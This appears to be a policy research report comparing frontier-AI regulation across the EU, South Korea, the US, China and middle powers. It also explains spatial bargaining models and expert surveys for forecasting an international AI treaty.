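*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) describes three measures of convergence. Degree is how much the variation between states falls over time, which researchers often measure with the standard deviation. Direction is whether the average moves towards stricter or laxer rules, and scope is the number of states affected.

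Suppose four states score 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a ten-point scale of how strictly they regulate testing before release. The average is 4, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 2.2. If each state tightens its rules by two points over the next five years, the scores become 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average rises to 6 but the standard deviation stays the same, so all four states have become stricter without converging.

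The states would have converged if the laxer ones had done more of the tightening. Final scores of 5, 5, 7 and 7 also average 6, but with a standard deviation of 1. A treaty set at 6 would then require each state to move by one point, whereas in the first case the laxest state would have to move by three. Governments everywhere can therefore tighten their AI rules without converging at all.

Similarity at a single date does not show convergence either, since the states may have started out alike. States can also converge on one part of a policy and diverge on another. In a 2006 study of natural resource strategies in Europe, cited by Faveri and Bhasin, Michael Howlett and Jeremy Rayner found that governments adopted similar broad goals but very different means of reaching them.

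### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

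The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also address large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, try to provoke harmful behaviour in tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They do not need permission to release the model. Schwab and colleagues point out that even the EU's rules do not require an outside evaluator, so developers can do the testing themselves.

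The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can request access to a model, require changes, fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or have the model withdrawn. The Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first choice, so it may rarely use the stronger powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its work.

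The EU amended its AI Act this summer, giving businesses that use AI more time without relaxing its demands on frontier developers. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, they also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. The duties on general-purpose models stay on schedule, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. When one company makes both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises the system, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

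One change in the omnibus slightly weakens the frontier rules. Schwab and colleagues note that the Commission lost its power to give general validity to a code of practice like the one that spells out how to assess and reduce systemic risk. The EU's most detailed safety procedures therefore bind only the companies that sign the code, though most of the relevant developers have signed.

South Korea has the closest equivalent. Its 2025 AI Framework Act and the 2026 implementing decree require AI businesses, including model developers, to assess and manage risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the Korean rules identify high-performance systems by a mix of compute, capability and social impact, with about 10²⁶ operations as the reference point.

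Unlike the EU's act, the Korean act does not name catastrophic dangers that developers must look for, such as weapons or loss of control, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, although the government was consulting in July on a notice for operators above the compute threshold. They are inconsistent on whether Korean developers must test their models. In their abstract, they find no binding evaluation duty on a model developer outside the EU, but in their section on evaluation they count Article 30 of the Korean act as one.

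### The United States

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The order sets no compute threshold. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or approval.

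Ten days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department used a different law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes' notice. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department acted after reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

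OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events support much of its case, since two leading developers held back models until the government was satisfied.

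It is much less clear what a developer has to do to satisfy the government. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same analyst who wrote the think tank's piece, reports that it was still secret in October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could not let a foreign or international body test its model before release, which could matter a great deal for a treaty. While the threshold stays secret, other states cannot copy it or check that the United States applies it.

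American states have been more open to regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold have 15 days to tell the state about critical safety incidents, which include some thefts of a model's weights and losses of control. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and allows about 72 hours for reporting. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

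The future of these laws depends partly on the federal government. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that seeks a uniform federal framework to override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which has no legal force. GCSP reports that the draft is meant to set a compute threshold comparable to South Korea's.

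### China

China's binding rules depend more on who can use a service than on how powerful the model is. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The filing rules set no compute threshold, and they exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

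The filing system gives Chinese officials more control before a public launch than officials in the EU or California have. But it was designed largely to control content, so whether a model passes may have little to do with whether it can help someone make a pathogen. A powerful model that a company uses only internally could avoid the system altogether.

Chinese guidance comes closer to Western frontier rules. GCSP reports that a framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations. It also reports that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. Another framework GCSP describes, by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a safety organisation, requires tests for extreme risks before release. That framework is evidence of one laboratory's intentions and does not bind other Chinese developers.

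### Does a shared threshold mean a shared duty?

GCSP sees a rough consensus in these rules that special scrutiny should begin at about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. The lower figure appears in California and New York law, South Korea's decree and, by GCSP's account, Chinese guidance, but the article gives no example of a rule that uses 10²⁷. The range comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that proposes it as an international standard.

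Two of the most important sets of rules fall outside the range. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the US federal government uses a secret test of cyber capability with no published number. The 10²⁶ figure may also be common partly because governments copied it. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which came before the other rules, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the federal government has dropped the figure while others have adopted it.

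| Rule | Legal force | Which models | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations; others by designation | Notify the Commission, test, assess and reduce risks |
| South Korea's Framework Act | Law | About 10²⁶ operations, with capability and social impact | Assess and manage risks |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | State law | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report; large developers also need a safety plan |
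| New York's RAISE Act | State law from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Large developers need a published safety plan |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, though the government has used export controls | Classified test of cyber capability | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding regulation | Public services that could shape opinion | Security assessment and filing |
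| China's TC260 framework | Guidance | Separate tier near 10²⁶ operations | Standards point towards testing for extreme risks |

The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the Commission and test the model before offering it in Europe, but would have no duties under California's frontier rules. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would cross every published threshold in the table. Its developer would have to report to a regulator in Brussels and publish a document in California. The developer's duties in South Korea would also depend on the model's capability and impact, and its duties in Washington would depend on a test whose pass mark it might not know.

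A common compute threshold would settle which companies an agreement covers, but not what they would have to do. That would still help negotiators, who could take the list of developers as given and argue about duties. GCSP also proposes pairing compute with demonstrated capabilities, which would bring the American approach closer to the others if Washington published its test.

The table shows that governments broadly agree that someone should test frontier models for the most serious dangers, but among these rules only the EU's clearly requires developers by law to do so. GCSP makes a stronger claim than the table supports, calling testing before release the strongest point of agreement. Its case also rests partly on frameworks from the Shanghai laboratory and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and neither framework binds a government.

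### What 74 national strategies have in common

Few countries have laws on frontier AI, but many more have national AI strategies, which set out a government's goals for AI and how it plans to reach them. Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies in 205 states and found 95. They analyzed the 74 that were public and in English.

They read the strategies to list recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread each strategy to see which items it contained. They recorded a 1 for each item present and a 0 for each item absent, kept the passage that supported each 1, and totaled the scores by year of publication.

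Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national AI research, 68 ethical use of AI, 61 building national capacity, and 59 becoming a leader in AI. Far fewer include commitments that would constrain a government or its companies. Human rights are a goal in 23 strategies. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation or focus on laws and regulation, and fewer than 35 include human dignity or diversity and inclusion among their principles.

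Almost every government can promise ethical AI because the phrase does not specify any requirements. A strategy can score a 1 for a single sentence or a detailed programme, so the 68 governments counted would not necessarily accept the same duty. Fifteen strategies include national security as a goal, but this count probably understates the concern, since many states deal with it in separate defence documents.

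Faveri and Bhasin conclude that states' AI strategies have converged, and have done so faster since 2020. Their evidence that the strategies are similar is much stronger than their evidence of a trend. They counted how often an item appeared each year, and those totals rise and fall with the number of strategies published, which was 18 in 2019 but only five in 2022. They acknowledge this problem but considered percentages unreliable too, because some years had so few documents. They also did not measure how far variation between states has fallen.

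National strategies can become similar because governments borrow from the same text. Faveri and Bhasin compared three regions and found that members' strategies matched the regional strategy most closely in the African Union. They suggest that governments with limited capacity to make AI policy used the regional document as a template. A shared template might make it easier for African states to negotiate together, even though the African Union's strategy is not binding.

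EU members follow the Commission closely on regulation and economic goals, but most give less weight to diversity and inclusion. Nordic and Baltic states share the broad values in their regional strategy but differ on practical measures.

### Rules in twenty middle-power jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in the EU and in nineteen states or territories that host no frontier developer. Their sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. They counted a document if it defined its subject as general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. Loss of control and significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always qualified as such risks. They left out defence and national security rules, court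 judgments and companies' voluntary commitments.

They then looked for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting. When a completed search found nothing in one of these areas, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

A search of twenty jurisdictions had found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions by 30 July 2026. Agreement appears broad in coverage, since sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and most of the binding documents did not define the class of models.

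The difference is clearest in provisions on evaluation. The study found 136 of these in sixteen jurisdictions, six of them in binding law. Ninety allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

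Incident reporting is weaker still, even though it is the measure governments support most widely in their speeches. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. The researchers found 27 reporting provisions in the others and in the EU, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample's jurisdictions has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Governments may find an international reporting duty easy to endorse partly because few have worked out what it would require at home.

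Prohibitions would also give treaty drafters little to copy. Of 127 bans and restrictions, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern harmful results. None takes effect at a set capability threshold. A rule against using AI for fraud can be enforced after the fact, but a rule against models that can design pathogens would require testing them before release.

South Africa had no qualifying provision in any of the four areas. The only candidate was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. Five months later, South Africa endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call. A government without its own rules may see more need for international ones, but South Africa would have to build the law and institutions from scratch to carry out what it endorsed.

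These figures may understate the force of some national rules. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order, and Japan also enforces requirements through government procurement. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look especially complete. Their survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot directly show whether the rules are becoming more alike.

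By a rough comparison over time, states' rules on one duty have become stricter on average and less alike. The survey found binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess systemic risk in the EU and South Korea. EU law also applies in France and Germany, so four of the twenty jurisdictions now have such a duty. If a jurisdiction scores 1 for having the duty and 0 for not having it, the average and the standard deviation were both 0 before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025. The average is now 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4.

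When adoption of a rule is measured as yes or no, variation among states rises until half of them have adopted it and then falls. The present divergence could therefore be the early stage of convergence, but further laws are coming slowly. Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and Chile's new government has not supported the bill it inherited. Kenya and Nigeria also have bills that would place duties on developers, but neither country had passed one by July.

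### Alike in law, alike in language, moving apart

The closest match in law is the duty to assess a powerful model's risks and keep a record of the results, which exists in some form in the EU, South Korea and California. The content of that duty still differs, and Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others that found no direct counterpart in EU law to California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". A treaty could require risk assessments and let each party keep its own categories, but the parties might then have trouble comparing the results.

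Companies' practices could become more uniform than states' laws. Some of the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a developer may find it cheaper to build one safe model than a separate version for each market. Schwab and colleagues report this argument and the opposing one, that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only European customers the full documentation. Developers seem more likely to apply a measure everywhere if it changes how the model behaves than if it only requires paperwork. They could still drop these practices if the EU relaxed its rules, unless other states also required them.

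States' rules and strategies on ethical use, testing before release and incident reporting are similar mostly in wording. But governments can also agree while using different terms. *No Fate But What We Make* (Schoch, 2026) used computer analysis to compare 37 American, European, Chinese and international policy documents from 2016 to 2024. The governments used distinct vocabularies, but their documents increasingly shared ideas about safety, ethics and the need for standards. Schoch sees this as a reason to work on compatible technical standards first. However, the documents predate the current American order and the California law, and governments that share ideas may not accept similar duties.

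The EU and the US federal government increasingly differ in how they define the frontier and how much they disclose. In 2023, the US used a public compute threshold, as the EU does now, but it has since replaced that with a classified test and private negotiations. Their powers over developers have become more alike, because both can now have a model withdrawn. The EU would do so under published rules, while the US has done so using export controls that were not written for that purpose.

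Congress could narrow this gap by passing a law like the Great American AI Act, which would again give the United States a public threshold and give its negotiators something to offer abroad. It could widen the gap by overriding the state laws without replacing them, because those are the American rules that most resemble Europe's.

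## How does a spatial model turn positions into a forecast of agreement?

Speeches and laws give a rough idea of what each government wants. Forecasting an agreement also requires working out which texts several governments would all accept. Political scientists often do this with a spatial model. They represent positions as points on a line or a map, and assume that a state likes an outcome less the further it lies from the state's own point.

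### Three states and one dimension

The simplest spatial model has a single dimension, such as the depth of an agreement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Treaty depth runs from 0 to 10. A treaty at 2 might require states to report serious AI incidents, one at 5 might require them to make developers test frontier models before release, and one at 8 might require them to admit international inspectors. The status quo, which continues if the talks fail, is 0.

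Each state has an ideal point, the depth it most prefers. State A's ideal point is 1, B's is 4 and C's is 7. A state's loss from any outcome is the distance between that outcome and its ideal point, so a treaty at depth 3 gives A a loss of 2, B a loss of 1 and C a loss of 4. A state joins only if it prefers the treaty to the status quo or, to keep the arithmetic simple, is indifferent between them.

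Without a treaty, A's loss is 1, because the status quo is one step below its ideal point. A treaty at depth 2 is one step above the ideal point and gives the same loss, so A accepts only treaties up to depth 2. In general, a state with ideal point *i* accepts depth *x* if |*x* − *i*| ≤ *i*, or any depth up to 2*i*. B therefore accepts anything up to 8. C's limit would be 14, which is off the scale, so C accepts every possible treaty.

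All three states together can go no deeper than 2. B and C can reach 8 if they leave A out.

These acceptance ranges don't depend much on the exact form of the loss. If losses grew with the square of the distance, A would still accept nothing beyond 2, because its choice depends only on which of the two distances is smaller. Mistakes about ideal points matter more. If A's true ideal point were 1.5, its limit would be 3, so an error in A's ideal point makes the error in its forecast limit twice as large.

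The model predicts a range of possible treaties, not a single one. If all three states negotiate, the treaty's depth should fall between 1 and 2, because every state prefers 1 to anything shallower. Within that range, A wants less depth and the others want more. Predicting where they would settle requires further assumptions about who makes proposals and who can tolerate delay, which bargaining simulations are meant to supply.

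The status quo can also change. If a serious incident made having no agreement as bad for A as an outcome at −1, A's loss from failure would rise to 2. A would then accept a treaty as deep as 3, though its ideal treaty would stay the same.

### From voters to veto players

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when voters' preferences line up on one dimension, the median voter's ideal point defeats every alternative in a majority vote. Anthony Downs used a similar model in 1957 to explain why two parties competing for votes tend to move towards the centre. If A, B and C were members of a legislature, they would adopt B's ideal point of 4, and A would have to comply.

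*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) points out that a district on the losing side of a legislative vote must still follow the law, while a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it. States can agree to let majorities bind them in future, but each must first consent to that arrangement.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes how, in 1987, the Single European Act replaced the norm of unanimity among European governments with qualified majority voting in many areas. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. States have no such voting rule for frontier AI, so a forecast has to start with whether each state would consent.

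Tsebelis calls an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo a veto player. Adding a veto player either shrinks the set of outcomes that all of them prefer to the status quo or leaves it unchanged. It stays the same when the new player's ideal point lies between those of existing ones, a result Tsebelis calls absorption. In the example, B lies between A and C, so the limit would still be 2 without B. The limit on a treaty among many states depends more on the position of the least willing state than on the number of states. Another hundred states with ideal points between 1 and 7 could join the talks without lowering the limit, but a single state with an ideal point of 0.5 would halve it.

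The same logic suggests a risk in starting with a shallow treaty. Suppose the three states first agree on a framework convention at depth 1, and that becomes the new status quo. A would then have what it wants and would reject any deeper protocol. B and C could adopt one between themselves, but A would join only if its position changed or they offered it something else.

Governments also need support at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with one another and with the domestic groups that must approve the result. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that could win this domestic approval. If a treaty needs the votes of 67 of 100 senators, ranked from least to most willing, the 34th senator determines how deep it can go. Suppose B needs such a vote and that senator's ideal point is 0.75.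 B can then ratify a treaty no deeper than 1.5, even though its government would accept 8, and B replaces A as the state that limits the treaty.

A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can help a negotiator who wants concessions. Putnam recounts that during the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. A government that says it could never ratify inspections may be describing its legislature accurately, or it may be bargaining. Public statements can therefore make acceptance ranges look narrower than they are.

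Putnam also argues that the less a country loses when talks fail, the smaller its win-set will be. He expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they make. For frontier AI, this would apply most strongly to a country that has its own leading developers and believes it is ahead.

### Adding a second issue

Negotiators rarely discuss only one issue. Suppose the three states also discuss controls on the spread of advanced chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A wants the strongest controls. If the first coordinate is depth and the second is the strength of controls, the ideal points are now A (1, 3), B (4, 1) and C (7, 2), and the status quo is (0, 0).

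Loss is now the straight-line distance on the map. A's loss from the status quo is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. The table gives each state's loss from the status quo and from three possible treaties.

| State | No agreement (0, 0) | Depth only (3, 0) | Controls only (0, 3) | Package (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.16 | 3.61 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.12 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| C | 7.28 | 4.47 | 7.07 | 4.12 |

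A rejects a treaty with depth 3 alone because its loss would rise from 3.16 to 3.61. B rejects controls alone because its loss would rise too. But all three accept a treaty that combines depth 3 with controls. A accepts more depth than it likes to get the controls it wants, and B does the reverse. This is issue linkage, in which states combine issues in one deal so that each can concede on issues it cares less about or in return for gains on others.

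In this example, linkage more than doubles the maximum depth A will accept compared with when depth was the only issue. With controls held at 3, A accepts any depth up to 1 + √10, or about 4.16, and B and C also accept the treaty at that limit. At depth 3, all three states accept any level of controls from about 0.55 to 5, so the package doesn't need to give A everything it wants.

B also matters more on the map than it did on the single line. On the line, B's ideal point lay between those of A and C, so B would accept any change that both of them accepted. On the map, B's ideal point lies off the straight line between theirs, so it can reject controls that both of them accept. Adding an issue can make new deals possible, but it can also give more states a reason to reject a deal.

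The Bonn summit of 1978, Putnam's main case, shows how linkage works. West Germany promised extra government stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Governments carried out nearly all of the package. Putnam argues that the deal also depended on a powerful minority inside each government that already wanted what foreigners were demanding. A spatial model that gives each state a single ideal point leaves out these internal divisions.

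Linkage works only if states have to accept or reject the package as a whole. If A could join with a reservation that removed its duties on depth, it would do so, and B would be left with the controls-only treaty, which it rejects. Negotiators who rely on linkage would therefore need to forbid reservations to the package's central parts.

Agreement is also harder when states want to move an issue in opposite directions. Suppose 0 represents today's controls and B wants them loosened, with an ideal point of (4, −3). B's loss without an agreement is now 5, and its loss from the package (3, 3) is about 6.08, so it rejects the package. All three states would still accept a smaller increase in controls, to (3, 1). Real negotiators could face this problem because of American chip restrictions on China. Linking chip controls to safety duties might make a deal more attractive to Washington but less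 attractive to Beijing.

### How much each issue matters

So far, depth and controls have counted equally. States may care much more about one than the other, so modellers give each issue a salience weight. If A's ideal point is (*a*, *b*), its loss from a treaty at (*x*, *y*) becomes √(*w*₁(*x* − *a*)² + *w*₂(*y* − *b*)²), where *w*₁ is the weight on depth and *w*₂ the weight on controls.

Changing the weights can change which deals A accepts, even though its ideal point stays the same. With a weight of 4 on depth and 1 on controls, A's loss is about 3.61 without a treaty and 4 under the package (3, 3), so it rejects the package, which it accepted when the weights were equal. With controls still at 3, the greatest depth it would accept is about 2.8. If the weights are swapped, that limit rises to about 7.1.

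A forecast therefore needs evidence of states' priorities as well as their positions, and priorities are harder to observe. A government can endorse controls, testing and wider access to AI in the same speech without revealing which it would give up first. Researchers can survey experts about how much each issue matters to a government, but the experts may also find this difficult to judge.

The model also assumes that the position a state prefers on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome on the other. That may be wrong for AI. If chip controls made it easier to check who was training large models, a state might accept deeper obligations because of the controls, apart from any concessions it traded between the two issues.

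### Does a deeper treaty lose members?

In the one-dimensional example, the states have to choose between a treaty with three members at depth 2 and one with two members at a depth of up to 8. A simple comparison multiplies depth by the share of the world's frontier development that the treaty covers. If A's companies did half of that development, a treaty between B and C at depth 8 would score 4, and the wider treaty would score 2. If A's share were above three quarters, the wider treaty would score higher. The measure is rough, since one uncontrolled model could do great harm, but it shows why it matters more which state stays out than how many join.

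George Downs and colleagues raised this trade-off in 1996 while discussing why states comply with treaties. Some scholars had argued that states generally comply well without much enforcement, and that most violations come from unclear texts or weak administrations. Downs and colleagues replied that states comply easily because most treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They suggested that one way to get deeper treaties is to admit only states that will rarely want to break the rules. They left open whether states have to choose between tackling a problem aggressively and including more countries.

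They later took a firmer view, and Gilligan quotes their 1998 claim that multilateral organisations that start small tend to become deeper than those that start large. In a simplified version of their model, eleven states line up from most to least cooperative and vote on a common policy. The median member is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five most cooperative join, which makes the policy much stricter.

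Gilligan replies that this result depends on every member having to adopt the same policy. Many treaties let members accept different levels of commitment. The Kyoto Protocol set separate emission targets for its members, and the Montreal Protocol left countries with different levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. If A joins with light duties, B and C don't have to lighten their own, and they benefit from whatever restraint A accepts.

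He illustrates this with five polluting states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. When all five join, the total falls to about 2.2, although the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. When the other four exclude it, the total is about 3.5, and three of them cut less than they would have in the wider treaty. The fifth state's cut benefits everyone else, so whoever drafts the wider treaty can ask the others for larger cuts before they would refuse to join.

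Gilligan accepts that the trade-off is real when members need a single policy, and gives the EU's common currency as an example. Whether frontier AI requires a single policy depends on the duty. States would probably need a common definition of a serious incident to compare reports, but they could have different reporting deadlines or pay different amounts towards a shared testing body. Strategic rivals might also insist on equal treatment. If neither the United States nor China would accept a tighter limit on training than the other, the less willing of the two would set the limit for both, even though the treaty could in principle assign different limits.

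Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single multilateral agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance is for each. Governments can tailor duties to each state better through bilateral agreements, but they have to negotiate many more of them.

The evidence from existing treaties is mixed. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examines several features of depth separately in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes were associated with more ratifications.

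The finding on monitoring is encouraging for an AI treaty with verification, but it calls for caution. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never reach negotiations or may produce no treaty. Their data cover only texts that negotiators agreed on, and inspections that important states would have refused may already have been removed. Governments may also accept inspectors at a chemical plant more readily than at an AI company with military customers.

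Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states make shallower trade deals in their first agreements because their preferences differ more, but expect no trade-off between breadth and depth in follow-up agreements. In a theoretical model of environmental treaties, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a small initial coalition can grow large. It also describes a choice between narrow, deep, long-lasting agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

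Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure depth. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, separates what members promise in a text from how much membership changes their behaviour. It estimates the change in behaviour from how much joint membership increases trade between two countries. The depth scale in the A-B-C example measures promises, which are all that anyone can measure so far for frontier AI.

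### What the model leaves out

The model could give a wrong forecast even if researchers knew every ideal point and salience weight exactly, because it assumes that B and C will carry out a treaty at depth 8 once they accept it. But each might gain most by breaking the treaty while the other complies.

Downs and colleagues show how this limits depth in an example with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to punish forever could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%, though both countries might gladly sign a deeper treaty.

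The type of rule also affects how easily a state can cheat. Downs and colleagues discuss treaties on oil pollution from tankers. At first, these treaties limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. After 1978, they required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Compliance with this requirement was almost perfect. A spatial model could place both rules at the same depth. For AI, states might comply better with a duty that outsiders can check, such as registering large computing sites, than with an equally demanding duty on what developers do inside them.

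Some states fail to comply without intending to cheat, because their legislature or another domestic group refuses to approve what the government promised. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. Modellers can allow for it by including domestic veto players, but they have to know who those will be when the vote takes place.

The model also leaves out side payments, such as money or technology that states offer in return for joining. Suppose B and C want to move from depth 2 to depth 3 in the one-dimensional example. Each gains 1 and A loses 1, so if the three states' losses are comparable, B and C could compensate A in full and still be better off. The joint gain grows until depth 4, twice the depth A would accept without payment. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. In an AI treaty, access to AI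 and technical expertise could similarly persuade developing countries to accept duties they would otherwise refuse.

Payments may work less well on a country with leading developers, because it already has the technology and may refuse to give up what it sees as a military or economic lead at any price the others could pay.

Finally, the model leaves out harm done by states outside the treaty. It assumes that B and C care only about the treaty's depth, so both accept depth 8 whether or not A joins. But if A's companies kept releasing dangerous models, B and C would carry the burden of strict rules and still be exposed to the danger. They might then refuse a treaty that the model predicts they would accept. A, meanwhile, could benefit from their restraint without joining. In Gilligan's pollution example, the fifth state is better off outside the treaty and joins only because he assumes that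 a refusal by any invited state blocks the whole deal.

Negotiators can make that assumption partly true by having a treaty enter into force only after certain named states ratify it. This protects B and C from acting alone, but it also gives A a veto over a treaty that they might have found worthwhile without A.

They can also try to reserve some benefits for members. Gilligan distinguishes benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as lower tariffs, from those they cannot, such as cleaner air. Members can withhold access to chips, testing expertise and markets, but mostly not protection from a dangerous model, because a model that no longer helps attackers is safer for everyone. In November, Macron suggested that market access should depend on the Paris Call's principles. If governments adopted this, developers and the states that host them would lose more by staying outside.

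## How could expert surveys place states and an international body?

The A-B-C example used invented ideal points, but a real forecast requires estimates of where each government stands. Political scientists have worked on the same problem for parties for decades. One of their main tools is the expert survey, in which specialists place parties, governments or institutions on numbered scales. Meijers and Wiesehomeier (2023), in *Expert surveys in party research*, trace 35 years of these surveys and call them indispensable. The standard source for European parties is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Its organisers designed it for parties, so adapting it to states and international bodies takes some extra steps.

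### How the Chapel Hill survey works

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey's organisers contact political scientists who specialise in parties and European integration, and each expert places the parties of a single country. *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020) reports that 421 of the 1,803 experts contacted (23.3%) completed the survey, and that they placed 277 parties in 32 countries. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 609 experts placed 279 parties in 31 countries.

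The survey averaged about 13 experts per country in 2019 and 20 in 2024, but some countries had far fewer. Only two experts completed the 2019 survey for Luxembourg and two for Cyprus. The 2024 data exclude Luxembourg because too few experts replied.

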